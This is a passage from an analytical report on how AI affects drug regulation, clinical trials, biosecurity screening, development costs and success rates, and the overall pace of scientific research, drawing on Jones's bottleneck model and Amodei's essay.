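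Suppose a manufacturer tests a camera system that looks for faulty vials and finds that it catches 99.5% of them. If the model then learns from the vials it inspects on Monday, the factory will have a different model on Tuesday, and nobody will have measured how well it works. The new model may be slightly better, but if a lamp was failing on Monday, it may have learned that dim pictures are normal.

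Under the draft, the manufacturer would have to document each change and decide whether to retest on data not used in training. That is manageable once a month, but a Bayesian optimiser changes its predictions after every experiment, which could mean dozens of these decisions a day.

One compromise is to freeze the model on the production line and let a copy learn in the background. The manufacturer tests the copy and swaps it in if it does better. Improvements arrive later, but the manufacturer always knows how well its current model performed in a test. The FDA draft is more open to models that change themselves. It recommends continuous monitoring and planned triggers for retesting, and a company can agree with the agency in advance on which changes it may make without asking each time.

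European regulators may also relax their position. The annex drew about 1,300 comments, according to notes of a February meeting (EMA, 2026). GMP Publishing's *European GMP regulations* reports that many respondents wanted rules based on risk instead of a ban on particular technologies. For a workshop that began on 30 June, EMA asked experts how to validate models that adapt, and whether some critical decisions would remain too risky whatever the safeguards and oversight (*Good manufacturing practice*, 2026). EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a meeting two weeks before the workshop, give early 2027 as the expected publication date.

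Drapeau (2026) argues in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* that lifting the ban might make little difference. A manufacturer must show that its test data is independent of the training data, which it can't do for a language model without knowing what the developer trained the model on.

Existing manufacturing rules apply to AI in the meantime. Scilife, which sells quality-management software, reports that an FDA warning letter from April 2026 had a separate section on inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing.

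### Trials in people

Legal requirements for human responsibility are strictest once a drug is tested in people. An ethics committee must review each trial before it starts. US rules require the committee to have at least five members, including someone whose main concerns aren't scientific and someone with no other connection to the institution. Participants must normally give informed consent. Each trial site also needs an investigator, usually a doctor, who takes personal responsibility for the trial there.

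Software can help with all of this work:

| Duty | What software could do | What a person must still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ethics review | Summarise the plan and find similar trials | Decide whether the trial may go ahead |
| Informed consent | Explain the trial, translate and answer routine questions | In the EU, a qualified member of the team must interview the participant; in the US, the investigator remains responsible for obtaining consent |
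| Care during the trial | Watch for side effects and suggest action | Supervise the trial and protect the participants |

The FDA draft doesn't change these duties. If the Drug A model wrongly sent someone home, the investigator couldn't blame the software, and the company running the trial would be accountable for its decision to use the model.

Naming an investigator on a trial gives participants someone to question and regulators someone to disqualify. It also gives the investigator a strong personal reason to read a form before signing it. It doesn't guarantee careful supervision, because the investigator can still sign without reading.

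The details of these rules could still change. The proposed EU Biotech Act contains an article on AI in clinical trials, and EMA minutes list planned guidance on AI in clinical development, with a workshop in early 2027.

### Dangerous materials and accidents

Some experiments could harm people outside the laboratory. Companies that make DNA to order can use software to compare each order with sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins. If the software finds a match, staff check who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate reason for the order.

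The law on screening is patchy. British guidance is voluntary. The 2024 US framework applied through the conditions of federal research funding, so it didn't cover every sale. A May 2025 executive order told officials to revise or replace it. The EU's proposed Biotech Act includes an article on biosecurity but isn't law yet.

The customer check is less useful when an AI agent orders DNA on its own, because the scientist named on the account may never have seen the order. A laboratory can easily fix this by requiring a named person to approve any order that the screening software flags.

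Remotely operated laboratories have a similar problem. A customer in another country can send instructions to the robots without meeting the staff, so the operator needs to know who the customer is, what the experiment will produce and where the product will go. These checks depend largely on the operator's own policies, though the safety laws at the site apply whoever wrote the instructions. For the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, US law also requires the laboratory to register with the government and name a responsible official, and everyone with access must pass a security check. These rules are designed for people who handle pathogens in the building, so they are harder to apply to a customer who directs the robots from abroad.

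If an agent tells a robot to mix two incompatible chemicals and the resulting fire injures a technician, nobody can sue or fine the agent, because software isn't a legal person. The laboratory's operator would usually be held responsible first, as the employer who let the robot run. The supplier might share the blame if its checking software was defective, and so might a customer who concealed the hazard. New EU liability rules, which cover products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. Under these rules, an injured technician could claim compensation for harm caused by a defect without proving that the supplier was careless.

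### Do the rules slow useful work?

Drug and safety rules certainly slow some automation, and the manufacturing annex is a good example. Suppose a factory produces 10,000 faulty vials a year. A fixed model that catches 99.5% of them misses 50. If a learning model would catch 99.8%, it would miss only 20, so delaying its approval by a year would let 30 more faulty vials reach patients.

However, learning can also make a model worse. If a bad update cut the detection rate to 98%, 200 faulty vials would get through in a year, 150 more than with the fixed model. If the factory caught the problem within a month through monitoring, only about 12 more would get through. On these invented figures, a blanket ban on learning models is too strict, but a factory should keep its model fixed unless it can detect a bad update quickly.

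The argument for speed is weaker in clinical trials, because the people who save time aren't the ones who take the risk. In 1937, more than 100 Americans died after taking a liquid medicine whose manufacturer hadn't tested whether the solvent was poisonous. The next year, Congress passed a law requiring evidence of safety before a drug went on sale. A better model might make such a mistake less likely, but patients can't check the model themselves.

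Rules have also done little to keep AI out of the early stages, where most closed-loop work happens. Companies can use AI in discovery without asking the FDA, and they had used it in hundreds of submissions before the agency drafted its framework.

Companies and academics asked the FDA to clarify the objectives of its proposed pilot programme on AI in early-phase trials and to set specific measures of success, RAPS's *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials* reports. Unclear rules are harder to defend than strict ones, because a company can design a trial around a demanding rule but can't easily plan around one that has been a draft for nearly two years. Finishing the guidance would remove some of the delay without exposing any patient to more risk.

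## How much time and money could AI remove from drug development?

New drugs would still take a long time to reach patients even if the FDA finished its AI guidance tomorrow. ITIF's *Harnessing AI to Accelerate Innovation in the Biopharmaceutical Industry* (2024) puts the average time from a successful drug's first trial in people to its approval at 10.5 years. The FDA's review takes about 1.3 of those years, and trials and the gaps between them take the rest. Laboratory and animal work takes several more years before the first trial.

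### Time, cost and success at each stage

| Stage | Typical time | Average cost | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discovery and animal tests | 3 to 6 years | $430 million per approved drug | No reliable figure |
| Phase I | 2.3 years | $25 million per candidate | 52% |
| Phase II | 3.6 years | $59 million per candidate | 29% |
| Phase III | 3.3 years | $255 million per candidate | 58% |
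| Regulatory review | 1.3 years | Small by comparison | 91% |

The success rates and the times from Phase I onwards come from a 2021 study by the trade group BIO and two data firms, which followed drug programmes between 2011 and 2020. The costs, in 2013 dollars, come from a survey of ten companies by the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development. The time for the first stage comes from a 2026 review, *AI in Drug Discovery*.

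Other published figures can look very different because they measure different things. Santoro (2026) puts the average study at about $4 million in Phase I, $13 million in Phase II and $20 million or more in Phase III. Companies often run several studies in one phase, and Tufts counted all of them. The FDA tells patients that a Phase I trial lasts several months, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. BIO's figure of 2.3 years is longer because it includes the wait for the next phase.

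It is harder to explain why the FDA says that only 25% to 30% of drugs get through Phase III, about half of BIO's figure. But the FDA's rates for the first two phases (70% and 33%) are higher than BIO's, so the overall odds are closer. About 6% of candidates would get through all three phases on the FDA's figures, and about 9% on BIO's.

### Why an approved drug costs so much more than its trials

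Trials cost about $339 million for a candidate that goes through all three phases. The figure usually quoted for a new drug, also from Tufts, is $2.6 billion. Failures and the cost of capital make up most of the difference.

The chance that a candidate entering Phase I ends up approved is

0.52 × 0.29 × 0.58 × 0.91 ≈ 8%

A company therefore needs about 12.6 candidates in Phase I for each approval. About 6.5 of them reach Phase II and 1.9 reach Phase III, so the trial bill per approved drug is

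12.6 × $25m + 6.5 × $59m + 1.9 × $255m ≈ $1,180m

Discovery and animal tests bring the total to about $1.6 billion. Tufts got a lower figure, $1.4 billion, because the drugs in its own sample succeeded more often.

The rest is the cost of capital, meaning the return investors could have earned elsewhere while their money was tied up. Tufts used 10.5% a year. At that rate, $100 million spent ten years before approval counts as $100m × 1.105¹⁰, or about $271 million. If approval came three years sooner, the same spending would count as $201 million. Saving time therefore lowers a drug's measured cost even if every trial costs the same. A year saved near the end lowers it more than a year saved at the start, because the company has spent much more by then.

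Estimates differ partly because researchers study different companies. Tufts used confidential data, mostly from large firms. In 2020, Olivier Wouters and colleagues used public accounts, many of them from smaller firms, and found a median of around $1 billion. Kulkarni's *Quantifying the ROI* reports that the consultancy Deloitte found an average of $2.671 billion at the 20 largest companies in 2025, up 20% in a year. Estimates also depend on the mix of diseases and on the assumed cost of capital and success rate. IQVIA Institute's *Global Biopharma R&D Boasts Increased Funding, Productivity and Product Launches in 2023* gives a combined success rate of 10.8% for 2023, compared with BIO's 8%.

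Cutting the cost of developing a drug by a quarter could save $250 million or $650 million, depending on whose cost estimate you start from.

### What better success rates would save

AI could make each stage cheaper or faster, or it could send better candidates into trials. In the table, only the Phase I and Phase II success rates change, while the costs and the other success rates stay fixed.

| Success rates | Chance of approval | Candidates per approval | Trial spending per approval |
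| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Historical | 8% | 12.6 | $1,180m |
| Phase I rises to 85% | 13% | 7.7 | $1,060m |
| Phase II rises to 40% | 11% | 9.1 | $990m |
| Both | 18% | 5.6 | $900m |

Raising Phase I success to 85% increases a candidate's chance of approval by more than half but cuts trial spending by only about 10%. The company still has to pay for the trials of the 6.5 candidates it needs in Phase II to get one approval. It saves only the cost of discovering the additional candidates that would have failed in Phase I and running their trials, which are cheap. Raising Phase II success to 40% is a much smaller improvement in percentage points, but it saves about 16%.

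The second row also assumes that the extra candidates do as well in Phase II as the others, but they might not. A molecule that did nothing in the body would have a good chance of passing a safety trial, and would then fail when researchers tested whether it worked.

### How AI-discovered drugs have done in trials

The 85% and 40% are close to the results of a 2024 study by Jayatunga and colleagues, *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* It found that drugs from companies built around AI had a success rate of 80% to 90% in Phase I and about 40% in Phase II.

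Those percentages come from small samples. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* reports 21 successes out of 24 in Phase I and four out of ten in Phase II. Sources also disagree on whether 40% is good for Phase II. Jayatunga and colleagues called it comparable to the historical average, whereas the data firm PitchBook compared it with an industry average of 29%, according to BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*. If the true rate were 29%, ten drugs would still produce four or more successes about a third of the time.

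The Phase I result is stronger, but the choice of drugs may have inflated it. The 75 compounds in the study included existing drugs that AI had matched to a new disease, and a drug that people have already taken safely is more likely to pass a safety trial. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* adds that companies used the label "AI-discovered" loosely and supplied much of the outcome data themselves.

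A newer count from IQVIA, which runs clinical trials and sells data about them, allows a better comparison. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) compares AI-enabled programmes at small companies with other programmes at companies of the same size. Over the latest three years, 75% of the AI-enabled programmes succeeded in Phase I, well above the rate for the others. The two groups did about equally well in Phase II, and too few drugs had finished Phase III to compare. If 75% of candidates passed Phase I and later stages kept their historical success rates, a candidate's chance of approval would be about 11%, and trial spending per approval would fall by about 8%.

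The investment bank Goldman Sachs was more optimistic. According to the newsletter article *Must AI cure cancer?*, it looked at roughly 100 AI-developed candidates and estimated an overall success rate of about 10%, compared with 6% historically, with gains in both Phase I and Phase II. So the Phase I advantage has held up, although it looks smaller than in 2024, and the counts disagree about Phase II. More results will take a while, as few candidates have got through Phase II. In *Clinical-stage AI-enabled therapeutic assets*, Haque, Sai-Palm and colleagues counted 117 AI-enabled drugs and other treatments that had entered trials by December 2025, of which 60 had completed Phase I and only eight Phase II.

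The difference between the phases may come from what each one tests. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* points out that Phase I mostly tests whether the molecule is safe, how well the body absorbs it and how long it lasts. Phase II also tests whether acting on a particular protein helps people with the disease. Chemists have large amounts of data on how molecules behave, but much less on what causes most diseases. Roland reports that the largest share of IQVIA's AI-enabled programmes used AI to design a molecule for a target that biologists already knew.

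### Rentosertib

Rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, is unusual because AI helped choose both the target and the molecule. The disease scars the lungs and makes breathing steadily harder. The drug's developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI to pick a protein called TNIK as the target, then used generative AI to design a molecule that blocks it. According to one of the lead investigators, nobody had previously linked TNIK to fibrosis.

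IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) describes the Phase IIa trial, a small early version of Phase II. Doctors in China gave 71 patients either a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks. They mainly checked safety, but also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a patient can blow out after a deep breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres on the placebo.

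That is encouraging in a disease where lung capacity usually declines. But each group had about 18 patients, and the 95% confidence interval for the highest dose was 10.9 to 185.9 millilitres, so the true improvement could be tiny. Only 67% of patients on that dose completed the treatment, compared with 88% on the placebo. Across the trial, seven patients stopped because of liver problems, though four of them were also taking nintedanib, an approved drug for the disease.

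In September 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first dose in a Phase III trial that will compare rentosertib with a placebo in about 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres over 52 weeks. The trial's main measure is how much lung capacity patients lose in a year, according to 金融界's *英矽智能候选药Rentosertib针对特发性肺纤维化的III期试验完成首例患者入组及给药* (2026), and the trial also tracks how long patients go before their disease clearly worsens. The trial registry lists October 2029 as the estimated date for the main results.

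Insilico says it took less than 30 months to go from discovering the target to Phase I. Fifteen months passed between the publication of the Phase IIa results and the first Phase III dose, and the Phase III trial will take about 37 months if it runs on schedule.

### Zasocitinib

Zasocitinib, the drug closest to approval, has a weaker claim to being an AI discovery. It is a pill for plaque psoriasis, a disease that causes scaly patches of skin. AIAIAI.FYI reports that in two Phase III trials, 69% to 71% of patients who took it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% on a placebo. Takeda, which owns the drug, expects the FDA's decision in the first quarter of 2027.

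Nimbus Therapeutics discovered zasocitinib by assessing more than 13,000 compounds with physics simulation and machine learning. The simulations calculated how tightly each compound should bind to its target, TYK2, a protein that biologists already knew was involved in psoriasis. Nimbus identified the compound in 2020. Peter Tummino, the company's head of research and development, told the trade publication PharmaVoice that he wouldn't call it the "first AI-approved drug".

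If the FDA approves it, many headlines will probably use the term anyway. They could fairly say that software helped to find the molecule, but the drug would be much weaker evidence that AI can work out what causes a disease, the ability that would most improve Phase II success. Rentosertib is the better test of that ability.

IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026) found that, as of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug discovered or designed by AI. The FDA doesn't record how companies discover their drugs, so any such count depends on what counts as an AI-discovered or AI-designed drug. Santoro expected the first group of AI-designed drugs to face Phase III by the end of 2026, but zasocitinib is the only prominent one with results. Generate Biomedicines has two Phase III trials under way for GB-0895, an asthma antibody it optimised with AI, and expects their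 main results in late 2028 or early 2029.

### Candidates that failed

| Candidate | Disease | Furthest stage | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DSP-1181 (Exscientia and Sumitomo) | Obsessive-compulsive disorder | Phase I | Appeared safe but didn't meet the trial's criteria |
| BEN-2293 (BenevolentAI) | Eczema | Phase IIa | Safe, but failed its tests against itch and inflammation |
| REC-994 (Recursion) | Malformed blood vessels in the brain | Phase II | Safe, but the early signs of benefit didn't last |
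| VRG50635 (Verge Genomics) | ALS, a fatal nerve disease | Phase Ib | A marker of nerve damage rose when it should have fallen |
| SGR-2921 (Schrödinger) | Leukaemia | Phase I | Two patients died from causes linked to the treatment |

Three of these five drugs passed their safety tests but then showed little or insufficient benefit. That fits the pattern in the success rates, though five well-known failures are not a random sample. The deaths in the SGR-2921 trial show that individual molecules can still be unsafe even if the average in Phase I is better.

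DSP-1181 was arguably the first AI-designed drug tested in people. Exscientia reported that the early research took less than 12 months instead of the usual four and a half years. Sumitomo abandoned the drug two years after the trial began, so the faster research did not give patients a new treatment. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* notes that companies also drop drugs because of competition or a change of strategy, which have little to do with the molecule.

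REC-994 is a reason for caution about rentosertib. In REC-994's Phase II trial, half of the patients on the high dose had smaller lesions, compared with 28% of those on the placebo. But Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025) reports that the trial gave little evidence of how effective REC-994 was, and Recursion dropped the drug in May 2025.

### Time saved before the first trial

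The largest claimed time savings are in discovery. Insilico's chief executive says the company typically takes 13 months to find a drug candidate, and once took nine, compared with about four and a half years by traditional methods. Recursion says it took 18 months to get from a biological discovery to a candidate for a cancer drug. IntuitionLabs found no peer-reviewed, cross-company study that had checked such claims. The claims are still plausible, because several companies report similar speeds and an AI model can evaluate a molecule much faster than a chemist can make it.

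The cost comparisons are less convincing. Insilico reports spending about $2.6 million to get from a target to a candidate, and its supporters often compare its early work with a traditional programme costing more than $400 million. That benchmark closely matches the Tufts figure of $430 million, which covers all discovery and animal work per approved drug, including failed projects. The $2.6 million covers part of the work on one drug that hasn't yet succeeded.

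On Tufts's figures, work before human trials makes up about 31% of what companies spend on developing a medicine, and about 43% once the cost of capital is included, because they spend this money so long before approval. Santoro's claim that discovery was never the expensive part therefore seems too strong. But AI can reduce only some of this spending, since a faster design program doesn't shorten a six-month animal study.

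Companies may be able to replace some of those animal studies. BioWorld's *AACR 2026* (2026) reports growing use of methods that replace or complement animal tests, such as miniature human tissues and computer models. The time saved depends on the test. The longest animal safety studies usually last six to nine months, but companies often run them alongside early trials in people, so dropping them would save money and spare animals without necessarily bringing approval closer. Replacing a shorter test that has to finish before Phase I would save time directly.

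### Time saved in trials

Clinical development took an average of 10 years in 2025, up from 8.9, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026). Enrolling patients for a trial took 16.3 months on average, up from 14.9, and IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that the gaps between trials grew by three months.

Enrolment is the obvious place to start using AI, which can search medical records for eligible patients faster than a nurse can. But AI can't increase the number of people with a rare disease, persuade patients to accept a one-in-two chance of a placebo, or give a busy hospital more staff. Some of the gain will also disappear if ten companies use the same software to compete for the same patients.

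The gaps between trials may be easier to shorten. Companies spend part of each gap analysing results, choosing a dose and writing the next plan, and AI can help with all of this. Several companies report large time savings on writing documents. *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2* gives examples ranging from 40% less time at Pfizer to a Novo Nordisk task that fell from more than ten weeks to ten minutes. All the figures come from companies that use or sell the tools, and nobody has independently replicated them. A trial report takes about four weeks to write, but an average of 83 days pass between the final data and an approved report, so even instant writing would leave almost two months of checking and approval.

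Better design could reduce the number of patients a trial needs. Suppose a model uses each patient's age, scans and medical history to predict how the disease will progress, and its predictions explain 20% of the variation between patients. If statisticians subtract this predictable part before comparing the drug with the placebo, a trial of 256 patients will be about as precise as an ordinary trial of 320. With steady recruitment, enrolment would also take 20% less time. The company would have to fix the method in advance and satisfy regulators that it was sound.

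A trial can save more by using a surrogate measure, an early sign, such as a blood test or a scan, that stands in for an outcome patients care about, such as survival. Lung capacity is a surrogate in the rentosertib trial, which would otherwise have to follow patients until enough of them had died. AI could search for earlier signs in scans or blood samples. However, researchers can only show that a surrogate is reliable by comparing it with the real outcome in trials long enough to observe both. Skipping this comparison can harm patients. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, which seemed a sensible surrogate, until a large trial showed that the drugs increased deaths.

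### What biology fixes

Psoriasis patients can have clear skin within 16 weeks, so the zasocitinib trials could measure success fairly quickly. Pulmonary fibrosis progresses slowly and unevenly, and a trial must last long enough for patients on a placebo to get measurably worse. The trial of admilparant, another drug for the same disease, also needed 52 weeks, even though Bristol Myers Squibb enrolled about 1,255 patients. *ALOFT-IPF* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the lower dose worked significantly better than the placebo but the higher dose did not, a result nobody would likely have predicted from chemistry.

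A trial can be shorter if it enrolls many more patients. If a drug slows the loss of lung capacity at a constant rate, the difference from the placebo after six months will be half as large as after a year. The number of patients needed grows with the square of the precision required, so a six-month trial would need four times as many, or 1,280 instead of 320. Recruiting the extra patients would probably take longer than the time saved by the shorter treatment, and the trial would miss any harm that appeared after six months.

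The rentosertib schedule suggests how much a trial could be shortened. The trial takes 37 months, including the 12 months needed to treat the last patient to join. If enrolment takes up the other 25 months, recruiting twice as fast would bring the results forward by about a year, and recruiting everyone on the first day would save about two years. Getting the trial below 12 months would require a different measure of success.

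Some other delays are biological. A drug that people will take for decades needs long safety follow-up, and testing a drug meant to prevent dementia may mean waiting years to see whether healthy people become ill. An accurate computer model of a patient could in principle replace some of this waiting, but researchers would need human data to show that the model was accurate.

### Could AI save a quarter of the time and cost?

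A widely repeated projection from Goldman Sachs's report *Byte-ology*, summarised in *Must AI cure cancer?*, is that AI could shorten drug development by 20% to 25% and lower its cost by 25% to 30%. The bank expects AI to save about three years, around half of that in discovery and much of the rest through faster recruitment and data analysis. Drug development takes 12 to 15 years, so a three-year saving matches the projected 20% to 25%. The bank expects the lower cost to come from choosing better candidates and running trials more efficiently.

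The projected saving of a year and a half in discovery looks cautious, since Insilico claims to save about twice that. The projected saving in trials is harder to believe at the moment, because clinical development took 1.1 years longer on average in 2025 than in 2024. That increase doesn't rule out the projection, since one year's average depends a lot on which drugs happened to finish.

The cost saving depends heavily on the Phase II success rate. If Phase I success rises to 85% and Phase II success to 40%, trial spending per approval falls by 24%, close to Goldman Sachs's figure. If only Phase I success rises, to IQVIA's figure of 75%, spending falls by 8%, and each trial would have to become about 18% cheaper to bring the total saving to 25%. Shorter timelines would add to the saving by reducing the cost of capital.

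The projection could easily be too high. The success rates come from about 100 drug candidates, few of which have finished Phase II, and companies may have used AI on easier targets first. Cheaper discovery could also lead to many more clinical trials competing for the same patients. Companies might spend their savings on harder diseases, where more drugs fail. That could be very good for patients, but the average cost of an approved drug wouldn't fall as much.

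Other projections are higher still. Citeline's *AI/ML Efficiency Gains Could Add Billions To Drug Revenues, Report Finds* describes a forecast by the consultancy Accenture that AI would cut costs by up to 45% and save four years. The forecast was based on interviews with 75 research executives, who know the process well but were estimating benefits they hadn't yet measured. AIAIAI.FYI's *Health & biomed* reported in November 2026 that the chief executive of Novartis expects AI to cut development from 12 years to eight within a decade.

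There is also a good argument that Goldman Sachs's figures are too low, because companies designed most of the drugs in today's success rates years ago, with much weaker models. If better models helped researchers choose targets well enough to double Phase II success to 58%, and Phase I success reached 85%, a candidate's chance of approval would be 26% and trial spending per approval would fall by about 35%. No trial results yet point to a gain of that size. At the average pace, a drug entering Phase I now would take almost six years to finish Phase II, so the first good evidence of how much the models of 2026 help drug development will probably arrive in the early 2030s.

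## How much faster could research progress as a whole?

Cutting a quarter of the time from drug development would be a big improvement, but some people expect AI to speed up research tenfold or more. Others think even extremely capable AI would soon be held up by work it can't do. The economist Benjamin Jones has built a model that can produce either result and shows which assumptions a tenfold speed-up requires.

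### Jones's model of research

*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) treats research as a collection of tasks, such as choosing a question, running an experiment or writing up the results. Machines, which include microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI, do some of the tasks, and people do the rest. AI's effect on progress depends on what share of the tasks it performs, how good it is at them, and how much the slowest tasks hold back the rest.

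The strength of these bottlenecks depends on a number called θ (theta), which describes how far excellent work on one task can make up for poor work on another. If θ were 1, progress would depend on the ordinary average of all the tasks, so brilliant enough work on one could make up for failure on the others. As θ falls, the weakest tasks matter more, and at minus infinity progress depends only on the slowest task.

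In his main examples, Jones sets θ to −1, which gives a harmonic average. Suppose a project has two equally important tasks, both done at a speed of 1, and AI makes one of them infinitely fast. The ordinary average becomes infinite, but the harmonic average rises only to 2, because the other task still takes as long as before.

To find the upper limit, Jones supposes that machines become infinitely good at every task they do. The rate of progress is then multiplied by

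(ρ(1 − s))^(−1/b), where b = θ/(θ − 1)

Here s is the share of research spending that initially goes to machines, and ρ (rho) is the share of their current tasks that people still do after automation. When θ = −1, b is 1/2 and the multiple is 1 ÷ (ρ(1 − s))². Jones sets s at 1/3 because labour accounts for about two-thirds of research spending in US and OECD figures.

An invented project shows where the square comes from. The project takes 12 months and costs $900,000. Machine tasks take four months and $300,000, and human tasks take eight months and $600,000. If the machines become instant and free, four months disappear. The project can also move the $300,000 it saves to the human tasks. With 50% more money, those tasks take five and a third months instead of eight, so the whole project runs 2.25 times as fast.

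If AI also takes over a quarter of the human tasks, the remaining ones would take six months at the old spending level of $450,000. Spending the full $900,000 on them cuts that to three months, making the project 4 times as fast. If AI takes over 90% of the human tasks, the project takes less than two days, which is 225 times as fast.

The last figure generously assumes that the project can spend 15 times as much on the few remaining human tasks and get them done 15 times as fast. That could work if many people can share the tasks, but not if the task is to wait for cells to grow.

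The limits also change a lot with θ:

| Share of human tasks that AI takes over | Limit if θ = −1/2 | Limit if θ = −1 | Limit if θ = −2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.4 times | 2.25 times | 1.8 times |
| A quarter | 8 times | 4 times | 2.8 times |
| Half | 27 times | 9 times | 5.2 times |
| 90% | 3,375 times | 225 times | 58 times |

With θ = −1, automating half of the tasks people now do falls just short of a tenfold speed-up. Reaching ten requires ρ × 2/3 to be no more than 1/√10, or about 0.316, so people can keep at most 47% of their present tasks, however intelligent the machines are. Jones calculates that machines would have to become about 100 times as productive as they are now if people keep 40% of their tasks, but only about ten times as productive if people keep 20%.

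Even the limit of 2.25 is probably too high for AI alone, because a third of research spending also covers buildings, electricity and equipment that AI can't replace. If AI does only half of the machine tasks and none of the human ones, the limit falls to 1.44.

### Is θ really about −1?

The most direct evidence comes from a 2019 study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones, which estimated θ in each of hundreds of scientific and technological fields. It was below zero in all of them and about −1 in the typical field. Even this evidence is indirect when it comes to better machines, because the study compared the people working on projects. A θ of −1 gives the harmonic average, which computer engineers use, under the name Amdahl's law, to calculate how much faster a whole system runs when they speed up one part.

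Jones also appeals to history in his talk *AI in Research & Development* (2026). Statistical software can do in seconds a calculation that would take an economist a lifetime by hand. Jones says economics doesn't seem to have advanced ten times as fast since such software arrived, though he admits this is hard to measure. Microscopes and telescopes improved human eyesight almost without limit, but biologists and astronomers still have plenty of problems they can't solve.

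This argument works well against the expectation that one excellent tool will revolutionize research, but less well against AI that can do many different tasks, because earlier tools such as the telescope never took over half of a scientist's job.

The model assumes that the research budget, wages and the price of machines stay the same, and that new ideas stay as hard to find as they are today. The multiples therefore describe an initial jump. The model also keeps the list of tasks fixed, although new tools often create new work for people, such as freeing a jammed robot.

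A tenfold speed-up in one field also wouldn't make the whole economy improve ten times as fast. Jones points out that the economy has its own bottlenecks, so slower fields would hold back overall growth. Smaller gains could still make a large difference. He considers a rise in annual productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6%, which after 150 years would raise living standards to about 47 times today's level, instead of about 15 times.

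### When approval becomes the bottleneck

In this model, human approval is a task like any other, and it can become the slowest one. If AI takes over 90% of people's tasks, the limit is 225. If its work then needs new human checks equal to another 10% of what people used to do, the work left to people doubles to 20% and the limit falls to a quarter of what it was, or 56.

Suppose a laboratory runs a campaign of 50 experiments, one after another, and getting a person's approval takes six hours on average.

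| Time per experiment | A person approves each one | A person approves the campaign once |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 hours | 400 hours | 106 hours |
| 12 minutes | 310 hours | 16 hours |

Making the robots ten times as fast makes the first laboratory only 1.3 times as fast and the second 6.6 times as fast. An approval rule that seems harmless with slow equipment can cancel most of the benefit of better equipment. This is a strong argument for the Toronto design, which requires only one approval per campaign.

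This doesn't justify dropping checks that work. Suppose a laboratory stops reviewing its findings and doubles its output from 100 a year to 200, but the share that are true falls from 90% to 40%. It now produces 80 true findings a year instead of 90, and 120 false ones instead of 10.

Bottlenecks also make errors more damaging. Jones points out that an AI model does very well if it gets 98% on a mathematics test, because a test adds up the marks, but a rocket missing 2% of its parts won't fly. He thinks language models aren't yet reliable enough to work without people double-checking the key components. If AI could check its own work well, people would have fewer checks to make and the limit would rise. But its checks would have to catch errors like the reversed stereocentre, which the agent missed in every test it ran on its own answer.

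### Mathematics and medicine

Jones expects the largest gains in fields where all the work happens on a computer, such as pure mathematics and software. In 2026, theoretical computer science moved about as fast as anyone could have expected. In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a decades-old conjecture that the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a long list of simple logical conditions can all be true at once. Lance Fortnow (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, reports that the result came with a software-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

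A month later, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a faster method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, another problem that had been open for decades. According to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, they wrote that AI had generated all of the main ideas and that their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify them. People still had work to do, but they had no physical experiment to wait for.

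Medical research is very different. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* reviews 14 tasks that a US occupational survey lists for medical scientists and judges that only six, including writing papers and grant applications, can be done with abstract reasoning alone. Only one of the five most important tasks is among those six. The other four involve work such as handling toxic materials safely and preparing tissue samples.

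These counts can go into Jones's formula. If AI did the six reasoning tasks infinitely well, and all 14 tasks mattered equally, people would keep 8/14 of the tasks and the limit would be about 7. If robots also took over preparing samples and operating the equipment, people would keep 6/14 and the limit would be about 12. These numbers are very rough because the survey doesn't show how long each task takes. But they suggest that self-driving laboratories could matter more than their modest acceleration factors imply, because they take over tasks that a better chatbot can't.

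Clinical trials are harder to fit into the formula, because extra money can't shorten much of the waiting. A drug that needs four years of laboratory work and then ten and a half years of trials and review would arrive only 1.4 times as fast if AI reduced the laboratory work to nothing.

### Amodei's compressed century

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made the best-known optimistic case in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He predicted that "powerful AI" would deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years of its arrival, a tenfold speed-up. By "powerful AI" he means millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields, thinks 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, and can control laboratory equipment.

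Amodei doesn't think intelligence can do everything. He lists several things that limit it, including the speed of cells and animals, missing data and the rules for clinical trials. His case for a tenfold speed-up rests on how he thinks biology advances:

1. A few major discoveries, perhaps one a year, arguably drive more than half of all progress. Most are tools or methods, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR.
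2. Talent seems to limit the rate of these discoveries more than money or experiments do. The same few researchers often make several of them, sometimes in small projects that nobody thought promising.
3. Many could have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.
4. Many of the discoveries don't depend on each other, so a large number of AI researchers could work on them at the same time.

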